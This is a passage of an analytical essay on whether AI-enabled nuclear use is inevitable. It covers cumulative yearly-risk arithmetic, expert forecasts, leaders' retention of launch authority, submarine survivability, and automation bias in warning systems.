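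## The argument that small yearly risks add up to near certainty

A second argument for inevitability is that if the world keeps running some chance of nuclear war every year, a war will come eventually, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. This argument does not require any state to give a machine launch authority. AI matters here only if it changes the yearly chance, for instance by making a false warning more convincing.

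### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the probability of nuclear use in any one year. The chance of getting through the year without it is 1 − *p*. Suppose *p* never changes and the years are independent, so what happens in one does not affect the odds in any other. The chance of getting through *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one nuclear use is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of nuclear use is 1% every year, the chance of a century without it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of nuclear use within the century. If AI doubled the yearly risk to 2%, that chance would rise to 87%.

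| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 10% | 18% | 18% |

### Snow's deadline and Hellman's roulette

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, made an early version of the argument in his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would speed up, other countries would join it, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

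Ten years later, no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident. Snow's forecast was conditional, though, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and much of what he feared happened anyway. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the superpowers went on building weapons for decades.

Snow was wrong to infer a date from this argument. The formula gives near certainty in the long run, but how long that takes depends entirely on *p*. A 95% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly risk of about 26%, and Snow gave no reason to think the risk was that high.

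Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, put the argument into mathematical form in 1985. He compared deterrence to Russian roulette in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 17% chance of dying on the first pull of the trigger and a 97% chance of dying within twenty. A gun with 600 chambers only makes the game last longer. Hellman concluded that global war was "a mathematical certainty" as long as its probability stayed above zero.

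He meant that the yearly risks would add up to certainty if the world stayed on its current path. His model also included a world that had given up war altogether and so no longer ran those risks.

### Whether the yearly risk can keep falling

Hellman also wrote, wrongly, that it made no difference whether the probability varied over time. As the last row of the table shows, if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total never passes about 18%. The world would then probably never have a nuclear war, even though every year would carry some risk.

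War is certain in the long run if the yearly risk always stays above some fixed level, however low. It is also certain if the risk falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 in 101 next year, 1 in 102 the year after, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* years without war is then 100/(100 + *n*), which is 50% after a century and 10% after nine centuries, and keeps shrinking. War is avoidable in the long run only if states keep reducing the risk fairly quickly.

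Hellman's 2008 advice fits this better than his 1985 conclusion does. He urged society to find ways to halve the threat, and then to "halve it again, and again, and again". If states did so on a regular schedule, nuclear war would not be inevitable.

Halving the risk once seems possible. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts how six policies would affect the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median expert thought that all six together would cut it in half. The most popular policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of every nuclear state, which the median expert expected to reduce the risk by 25%. The second most popular was "failsafe reviews", in which each government looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken or accidental launch. The median expert expected these reviews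 to reduce the risk by 20%, but gave each of the two policies only a 15% chance of adoption.

Halving the yearly risk once, from 1% to 0.5%, would still leave a 39% chance of nuclear use within a century. Later halvings might be harder, once governments had taken the easy steps. Even abolishing nuclear weapons might not bring the risk to zero. Hellman pointed out in *Nuclear War* that people would still know how to build the weapons and would be under great pressure to do so in a war.

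The yearly risk may well have a floor above zero, but how high that floor is matters more than whether it exists. If the risk stayed at a floor of 0.01% a year, nuclear war would be certain eventually but would have only about a 1% chance of happening in the next century.

### Where the 1% comes from

Hellman reached the figure of 1% a year in stages. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, says his 2008 paper was apparently the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. That paper considered only one way that deterrence could fail. He compared this risk to having 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants built around one's home. At the accident rate he gave for a modern plant, that is roughly 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century. He considered this a lower bound because it left out every other route to war.

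Hellman later put the risk at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three, by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. He argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that 10% is too high, because the world has lived with mutual deterrence since about 1955 without a nuclear war. Hellman (2022) calculates in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the chance of getting through sixty years at that rate was only one in 400. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. There has been one crisis as grave as Cuba in 66 years, so there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and he doubts the world would survive them all.

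His case against a yearly risk of 10% is much stronger than his case against 0.1%. He puts the chance that a crisis like Cuba leads to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. If it were exactly 10%, one such crisis every 66 years would produce a yearly risk of 0.15%, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. For these crises alone to produce a yearly risk of 1%, about two in three would have to end in nuclear war. Less serious crises add to the risk, but he leaves the question of how much to future studies.

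Those who handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 also disagreed about the danger. President Kennedy's speechwriter recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Using Kennedy's odds instead of Bundy's in this calculation raises the yearly risk at least thirtyfold.

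### What the absence of nuclear use since 1945 shows

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly risk is a constant *p* and the years are independent, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. That chance is below 5% if *p* is higher than about 3.6%, so 3.6% a year is the 95% upper bound on the risk.

The 81 years without nuclear use are decent evidence against very high estimates of the yearly risk, but they don't help much in choosing among the lower ones. The chance of going that long without nuclear use is 44% at a yearly risk of 1% and 92% at 0.1%. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although the two risks imply very different chances of nuclear use over the next century.

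The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also don't help much in estimating the yearly risk of nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers their relevance today "highly questionable". In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, so its leaders did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

Near misses can add information that a count of wars leaves out. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. It had made so few flights that a single crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. But its tyre failures had been a warning sign. They were ten to a hundred times as frequent as on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of them punctured a fuel tank, which is also how the fatal crash began.

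Nuclear false alarms and crises could be warnings of this kind, but they are harder to interpret. Each one shows that something went wrong and that something stopped it from going further. To estimate a probability from a near miss, an analyst has to judge how likely the last safeguard was to fail. Often that safeguard was one person's judgement, and nobody can measure how often that person would have chosen differently in the same situation.

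The risk has also changed over time, and one year can affect the next. For example, Moscow and Washington set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, so a very dangerous year may have made later ones safer. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk was high and that the superpowers avoided war by managing it, sometimes only barely. They credit direct communication and having hours to decide, among other things, and they expect AI to shorten that time.

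If the risk varied, the 81 years without nuclear use still limit how high its average could have been over the whole period, but not how high it is now. If AI changed the odds five years ago, for example, five years without nuclear use would rule out only a yearly risk above about 45%.

Finally, survivorship bias weakens the inference from the years without nuclear war to the yearly risk. Anyone who looks back will find a past without a nuclear war that killed everyone, whatever the odds of one were. This matters most for estimating the risk of a war that ends civilisation, and much less for smaller nuclear attacks, which would have left plenty of survivors to record them.

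### What forecasters expect

Unlike a historical average, a forecast can take account of current politics and technology. The largest survey of nuclear experts is the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues. They asked 110 experts, 401 members of the American public and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) for the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The table shows their answers alongside those from two earlier expert surveys, with each converted to a yearly risk.

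| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

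The 2024 figures leave out any nuclear use that kills fewer people, so they should be lower than the others. But they are also well below Hellman's 1%, which is for a major nuclear war. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of such a catastrophe within a century would be about 22% using the experts' median forecast and 5% using the superforecasters', neither of which is close to certainty. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Few of the experts came from Russia, China or the Koreas.

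More recent surveys of strategists give gloomier results, partly because they report how many people expect an event instead of averaging their probability estimates. Malay Mail's *Korea seen obtaining nukes inside of decade* (2025) reports that in the Atlantic Council's survey for 2025, 24.2% of respondents expected North Korea to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and 51.6% expected no nuclear use by anyone. The next edition, *Global Foresight 2036*, polled 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025, and the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of them expected another world war within the decade. These percentages are not probabilities of war. If everyone in a group raised their estimate of the chance of war from 45% to 55%, the share predicting war would rise from zero to 100%.

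### How much of the risk comes from AI

None of these forecasts isolates the risk that AI adds. The closest is the 2024 survey's question about "AI risk assessment", one of the six general policies. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. If the policy worked only by making AI less dangerous, those answers would imply that AI accounts for at least that share of the risk. But a world in which governments adopted such a policy might also be safer for other reasons.

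Experts and superforecasters in the survey also estimated the chance of a launch by 2030 by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, an error that faulty AI warning software could cause. The median estimate was 1.3% among experts and 0.1% among superforecasters. Again, these estimates do not isolate AI's contribution. In another survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54% of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but that result does not show by how much.

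It is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower the yearly risk over the long run. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race to build advanced AI would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. But they acknowledge that such AI might misread opponents less often than people do, and might help monitor arms control agreements. If AI halved a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of nuclear use within a century would fall from 63% to 39%.

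The cumulative argument is therefore mainly about nuclear weapons. It gives a good reason not to rely on deterrence forever at anything like today's risk, but Snow and Hellman could make it without mentioning AI. If AI doubled the risk from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of nuclear use within a century would rise from about 63% to about 87%. AI would be the cause of the first use in about half of those cases, so the chance of an AI-caused first use within the century would be about 43%.

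AI-enabled nuclear use could also become nearly as likely as nuclear war without AI making war any more likely. If armed forces use AI throughout their intelligence, planning and warning, almost any path to a nuclear launch will include a decision influenced by AI. The claim that AI-enabled nuclear use is inevitable would then mean little more than that nuclear war is inevitable, and it could be true even if AI had prevented more nuclear wars than it caused.

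## The argument that leaders will keep the launch decision for themselves

Competition and accumulating risk may put leaders under pressure, but a machine can launch nuclear weapons on its own only if a leader decides to let it. Most leaders will probably refuse, mainly because a leader whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to hurry.

### Why a secure force lets a leader wait

Suppose satellites detect what looks like an attack, and the leader cannot tell whether it is real. The leader can launch at once or wait to see whether anything explodes. The consequences of each choice depend on whether the state has a secure second-strike capability.

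| Force and choice | If the attack is real | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Secure force, launch at once | The state retaliates | The state starts a nuclear war |
| Secure force, wait | The state retaliates later | Nothing happens |
| Vulnerable force, launch at once | The state retaliates | The state starts a nuclear war |
| Vulnerable force, wait | The state cannot retaliate | Nothing happens |

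A leader whose nuclear force can survive an attack does better to wait, however likely the attack seems, because waiting avoids starting a war over a false alarm and still allows retaliation if the attack is real. A leader with a vulnerable force risks starting a war over a false alarm by launching at once, but risks losing any chance to retaliate by waiting. For this leader, the more likely a real attack seems, the stronger the case for launching at once, and for using a machine that could launch faster.

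A secure force also makes the attack less likely, because an enemy that expects retaliation gains nothing by striking, whether the retaliation comes in ten minutes or in a week. Very little of the force has to survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

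The United States always has missile submarines at sea, as O'Brien pointed out in his reply to the dead hand proposal. It keeps launch on warning available by choice, and a president could drop the option without building anything new. If a president did so, a real attack would destroy the missiles in their silos, and American planners would lose the chance to hit enemy missiles that had not yet taken off. Those are reasons to want a fast launch, but they are poor reasons to let a machine order one, because the president would still have hundreds of warheads on submarines.

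In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) ties risky uses of AI to a state's doubts about its second-strike capability, as he and his co-authors did in 2019. The argument from stability therefore gives no reassurance about states with such doubts.

### Why leaders guard the decision

Singer (2026) argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that political leaders will not give up the launch decision. Peter W. Singer writes about technology and war, and no author has more books on the American military's professional reading lists. He finds it absurd to think that politicians who would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee would let one start a nuclear war. He thinks Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that people would keep the launch decision because leaders usually trust their own judgement and neither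 man had ever considered giving it up.

In a democracy, Singer adds, merely proposing the change could end a career. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

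This argument is convincing while the leader is alive and in touch with the forces, but much less so for what happens after the leader's death. A dead hand takes power away from successors and generals, not from the ruler, so a dictator who distrusts his officers could still want one. Leaders also haven't always kept the decision for themselves, since some have authorised officers to use nuclear weapons without a further order.

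Public opinion is a weak safeguard as well, because voters can object only to what they know about. Horowitz and colleagues note that if the Soviet Union did deploy Perimeter, it did so without telling the Americans, even though such a system would normally be meant to deter them. Singer also thinks no elected leader would dare to consider changing a command system that is three generations old and cost many billions of dollars. But the United States is already rebuilding that system, so its age is less of a barrier to change now than at any time in decades.

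### How little speed is worth

Armed forces turn to AI to save money, time or staff, or to improve at things they do badly. Singer thinks nuclear war creates hardly any of this pressure. In the first four weeks of the conventional war with Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones found them, and each side then had to work out whether it had hit anything and whether to try again. AI speeds up each round of this process. Nuclear planners mostly choose large, stationary targets in advance and do not expect weeks of repeated strikes.

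The comparison holds for cities, bases and missile silos, but not for mobile missile launchers, which are hard to find. A state that hoped to disarm Russia or China would have to hunt for their launchers much as American drones hunted for Iran's. Even so, AI would only do the searching. The attacker chooses when to launch a first strike, so a person would have plenty of time to decide whether to order it.

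As evidence that China takes the same view, Singer cites *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA uses these notices to invite companies to bid for work. Singer reports that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once".

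The notices are weak evidence about nuclear forces. All were unclassified, and the PLA wrote them largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, so one would expect no requests for nuclear launch software whether or not China wanted any. They also did not try to count requests by military task.

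Two kinds of request that the PLA did make are more informative. It wanted software that could predict political events from news, social media and business data and help with strategic decisions, partly because it thinks its officers are weak at making decisions. This suggests an interest in AI that advises leaders rather than replaces them. The PLA also asked many times for AI that could find submarines, which matters more to the nuclear balance than the lack of requests for launch software.

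### Whether anyone could show that the machine works

A machine would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, a problem that critics of the dead hand proposal had already raised. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, illustrated it in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez using the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program of the 1980s that estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack. The program drew on signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior officials. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they did, and much of the data was worthless. Horowitz and colleagues add that intelligence officers tended to submit whatever fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's output then strengthened those fears.

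An enemy could corrupt the data. Carefully altered inputs can make a neural network misclassify them with high confidence, and an attacker who tampers with the training data can make it learn false patterns. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that nobody had a solution to the problem of altered inputs. Singer still listed it among the main barriers in a 2026 essay.

AI improved enormously between those two dates, and by late 2026 it was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, but he was describing models that are now more than a year old. We can no longer safely argue that a machine must be a worse analyst than a tired officer. The lack of training data on nuclear war does not prove that it would be worse, since Petrov had never seen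 a nuclear war either. He reasoned that the United States would not start one with only five missiles, and a good current model might well reason the same way.

The objection that still holds, which Scharre raised with Rodriguez, is that nobody can test a system's judgement about surprise attack the way a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line or engineers can try out a self-driving car on real roads. If a system put the chance of an attack at 70%, its operators would have no past attacks to check that estimate against. They could ask the system for its reasons, but the answer might not reflect how it had reached the number. These problems would remain even if the system were more intelligent.

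Progress in AI also helps the attacker. Anthropic's Mythos model has discovered security flaws in software, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that such discoveries will help states confuse or delay an opponent's warning systems, though probably not take them over. Leaders would not get proof that a machine was safer than the officers it replaced. A cautious leader would therefore keep the launch decision, but one who expected to lose the whole arsenal might hand it to a machine without proof.

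### How AI could help people keep the decision

Many opponents of delegation would like more AI in other parts of NC3 because it could weaken the reasons for delegating, most clearly the lack of time to decide. On Blair's timeline, up to ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the last ICBM launch. If software cut three minutes from the time needed to transmit orders and for crews to carry them out, the president could deliberate for ten minutes instead of seven, without giving a machine any role in the choice. Horowitz and colleagues think automation can give leaders more time in this way, but they warn that removing steps also removes chances to stop a mistake.

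Missile targeting after the Cold War illustrates both effects. The United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, and Russia removed the targets from its own. Horowitz and colleagues think both governments were comfortable with this partly because software could restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch would still send them towards the United States.

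Better warning would help too. Sensors collect far more data than people can read. O'Brien cites a 2014 finding that the US Navy was using as little as 5% of what its sensors collected. AI could sort through more of it and catch false cues that a tired analyst would miss. The wording on the screen also matters. The Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov when the satellite had measured only a flash. A display that read "flash" would have left the interpretation to him. Horowitz and colleagues favour this kind of design, though they accept that the extra step takes time.

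They also suggest ways to transmit orders after an attack. Uncrewed aircraft that stay up for days could relay messages if an enemy destroyed the communications satellites. Networks could automatically route traffic around jammed or broken links. Each would weaken the case for a dead hand.

Scharre told Rodriguez that AI could make preparations for a surprise attack even harder to hide. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence saw the forces gathering and shared what it knew with European allies. A leader who can see that nobody is preparing to attack has less reason to believe a false alarm. Shanahan says AI could also help monitor arms control agreements and keep warheads safe, but he expects the danger from much faster decisions, or from less human involvement in them, to outweigh the benefits.

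Unfortunately, surveillance that can show a state it is safe can also show it where its rival's missiles are.

### Whether AI could find the submarines

The case for waiting depends on weapons staying hidden. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to use them, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. If AI made any of these practical, states that now feel secure would move to the bottom half of the table above and again face pressure to launch quickly.

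Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI would most plausibly help by combining many faint signals, such as sonar readings, small disturbances that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones could then patrol and follow whatever the other sensors found.

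Horowitz and colleagues go through what an attacker would have to do:

1. Keep sensors wherever a submarine might be.
2. Detect something, and establish that it is a missile submarine.
3. Fix its position and pass that position on to other forces.
4. Hold the track, perhaps for hours, until a weapon comes within range.
5. Do the same to every other submarine at nearly the same time, before any of them can respond.

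AI helps most with the second step, and the other steps run into physical limits. Small, cheap drones carry short-range sensors, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Their batteries also run down. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Messages travel only a short way underwater and carry little data, so drones would need relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy could jam.

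The fifth step is harder than it sounds. If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each target, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying one raised to the power of the number of targets.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 1 | All of 10 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
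| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker that was 99% sure of destroying each of ten submarines would still face about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and each carries 200 warheads. This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A new sensor that worked on one submarine would probably work on its sister ships, so the real chance of destroying all ten could be higher than the table shows. But a flaw in the sensor would also affect every attack, and the attacker could not discover it without starting a nuclear war.

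Defenders would adapt too. They can jam or destroy sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours about a recent paper by Tom Stefanick that covers many such moves and countermoves. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond.

Such confidence has limits. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A breakthrough in detection could also come from outside AI. Reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, and *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) examines whether they could be used to locate a submarine. JASON, a group of scientists that advises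 the US government, had earlier reached what the paper calls a "rather negative" conclusion about the method in the open ocean. The paper revisits it because detectors have improved and because China, India and North Korea have changed the naval situation.

### The case that an AI lead could expose them

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the best argument that submarines and mobile launchers could become vulnerable by the mid-2030s. He accepts that AI will not simply spot submarines in existing data. But he argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make the equipment about ten times cheaper for the state that leads in AI while its rival's costs stayed the same.

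That state could then fill low orbit with radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, and add satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. Pimpale writes that some laser frequencies can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would shoot down any missiles that survived. The United States is pursuing versions of the radar network and the interceptors, and plans to launch the network's first satellite in 2028.

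The economic argument is weaker than it looks. Pimpale relies on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of these costs, total costs would fall to between a third and a half. To cut total costs to a tenth, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale thinks component prices would fall steeply, since a device that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand. Even so, a tenfold saving without any progress in robotics seems optimistic.

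His missile defence example requires an even larger saving. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor whose cost falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

On submarines, Pimpale disagrees with Horowitz and colleagues mainly about underwater drones. He concedes that satellites could reveal a submarine only briefly and that drones would then have to follow it. He thinks drones are limited now because they struggle to operate without human guidance, a problem AI could plausibly solve. Horowitz and colleagues put more weight on power, sensor range and communication, where better software helps less. Winter-Levy's 2026 account cites the same physical obstacles. On this evidence, submarines will probably stay hidden through the next decade. The main doubt is whether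 AI will speed up research so much that the leading state can deploy something new before its rival responds. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that progress of that kind "could really change the calculus".

### Which states are most exposed

Mobile launchers will probably become vulnerable before submarines do. They move across land, where radar works, and their crews rely on netting, tunnels and bridges to hide them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track them well enough to strike. Horowitz and colleagues doubt it. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 24 kilometres away by the next pass, and its crew will use decoys. The attacker would also need to find every launcher at once, and the last column of the table shows how hard that is. But more satellites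 would shorten the gaps, and AI would help here by searching the images quickly enough for the results to be useful.

Russia and China both depend heavily on mobile launchers. Their submarines tend to stay near home, where their own forces can protect them. To threaten the whole United States, China's submarines would also have to pass through narrow straits between the islands off its coast. China's land-based missiles can already reach the whole country, so each half of its force makes up for the other's weaknesses. China has also long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads, about 16% as many by Singer's count.

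Britain has no such backup. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and it normally keeps only one or two of them at sea, so an enemy would need to find very few targets. The submarines must pass north or south of Ireland to reach deep water. But Horowitz and colleagues cite John Gower, a British rear admiral, who thinks that watching even those passages would take a large number of sensors, which British forces could jam or destroy.

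The United States is the least exposed, because its submarines are very quiet and reach the open ocean directly from both coasts. Yet they are the submarines China most wants to find. Probasco and colleagues found PLA notices requesting AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, and map the sea's background noise and temperature, which affect how sound travels. The notices show what the PLA wants, but not whether any of it works.

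North Korea is probably worst off. It is small and closely watched, and it has few nuclear weapons at sea to fall back on if an enemy finds its launchers. Its ruler also has reason to expect an attack on himself. If AI-assisted tracking ever pushes a state to delegate the launch decision, that state is more likely to be North Korea than any of the larger powers.

### What a frightened state would do

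A state may act as if it has lost its second-strike capability even when it has not. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who merely believe that AI threatens their deterrent may put forces on higher alert or hand launch authority to others. Pimpale expects the same belief to produce larger arsenals and more reliance on launch on warning, well before the satellites are finished. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a Bulgarian news site's summary of an essay by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, reports their concern that states which fear AI-assisted attacks on their command networks may also cut the number of steps needed to retaliate.

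Delegation is only one of these responses, and among the least appealing for most states. A state can make its force safer without giving up control of it by adding launchers, improving decoys or building quieter submarines. A state that cannot afford these can move to launch on warning, which requires no new machine and leaves the leader in charge. Insecure states are therefore much more likely to rush human decisions than to automate them.

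AI could make war more likely even if people nominally keep control of the launch decision. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), a co-author of a RAND study warned that AI might convince people they would lose if they hesitated, and so give them "itchier trigger fingers".

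## The argument that human control can survive in name only

A leader can refuse to give a machine launch authority and still have little control over the outcome. Software could determine what appears on the president's screen, how likely an attack looks, and which responses are listed. A president who then approves the top response has legally made the decision but contributed very little to it.

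People who hold this view mostly accept that leaders will not hand the launch decision to a machine. Much of their concern is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

### Four versions of the worry

Shanahan worries most about AI that the people making decisions don't know about. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of systems outside NC3 feed or could feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model for a routine summary of reports, and an assessment that shapes nuclear options might later draw on that summary without mentioning the model. Shanahan fears that leaders would then have "false confidence in the information" before them. Errors could also grow as one model's output became another's input.

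Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in a July 2026 speech that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "clearly insufficient". He warned that leaders with little time to decide might receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. In his September editorial for the association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he adds that such a menu could leave out creative solutions that people would have thought of.

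The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is "not clear what constitutes meaningful human control" if leaders are relying on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time available so much that they have to rely on it to keep up.

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is mainly about AI outside nuclear systems. SIPRI sees less danger in removing people from decisions than in "undermining the conditions needed to exercise human input".

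The four draw different conclusions. Shanahan does not want to stop the military adopting AI, and expects many uses to add value at little risk. Kimball would keep AI out of nuclear target selection altogether. SIPRI thinks the danger depends heavily on a country's nuclear posture, and is greater for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes, than for France, China or India. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, thinks governments do not yet know enough about the risks. It points out that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

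### One alert, step by step

In a hypothetical American warning system, AI combines sensor data, assesses the threat and suggests responses. There is no public evidence that any state has built a system that does all three.

A satellite picks up a hot flash over Siberia. A model merges the satellite data with radar and other intelligence and shows the warning team a single missile track with a single confidence score. This could be very useful. Agahi suggests that software could compare the flash with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or detect odd patterns that suggest a faulty sensor. The officer on duty can still overrule the model by reporting low confidence, and on Blair's timeline she has about three minutes to do so. To overrule it, she needs to see what each sensor recorded before the model merged the data, and to know what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

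The system then estimates whether the launch is an attack, a test or an accident. SIPRI thinks AI is good at predicting physical outcomes, such as where a missile will land, but much less reliable at inferring intentions from actions. The advisers on the emergency conference can reject the system's estimate, but to do so they need evidence that the model has not already used, such as a call to Moscow. They also need to know which of their reports AI helped to write, because three intelligence summaries that agree look like three separate opinions even if they all came from one model.

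Finally, the system ranks the possible responses and forecasts the damage each would do. The president can legally reject the whole list, but has less time than anyone else and is furthest from the original data. For the president to seriously consider waiting, it would have to be on the list, with an estimate of what the country would lose by it, and it would help if someone on the call were willing to argue for it. Singer notes in AI Frontiers that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first few days, and Kennedy's team had time to drop them. According to SIPRI, even the wording and layout of the list could influence the choice.

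After the president's decision, the launch crews check the codes and not the reasons, so they would not catch the mistake.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) describes lower-risk applications as those that allow time for human review, have clear standards for judging the output, and can be isolated if they fail. Data-merging software could largely meet these criteria, since engineers can check it against recordings of real missile tests, but threat assessment under launch on warning would not meet them.

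### Why two sensors may count as one

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. These numbers are only illustrative.

The sensor sounds excellent, but one alarm from it means only about a 9% chance of an attack. Over 10 million such occasions there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. There would also be 9,999,000 occasions without an attack, and the sensor would give a false alarm on 9,999 of them. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real. As a formula:

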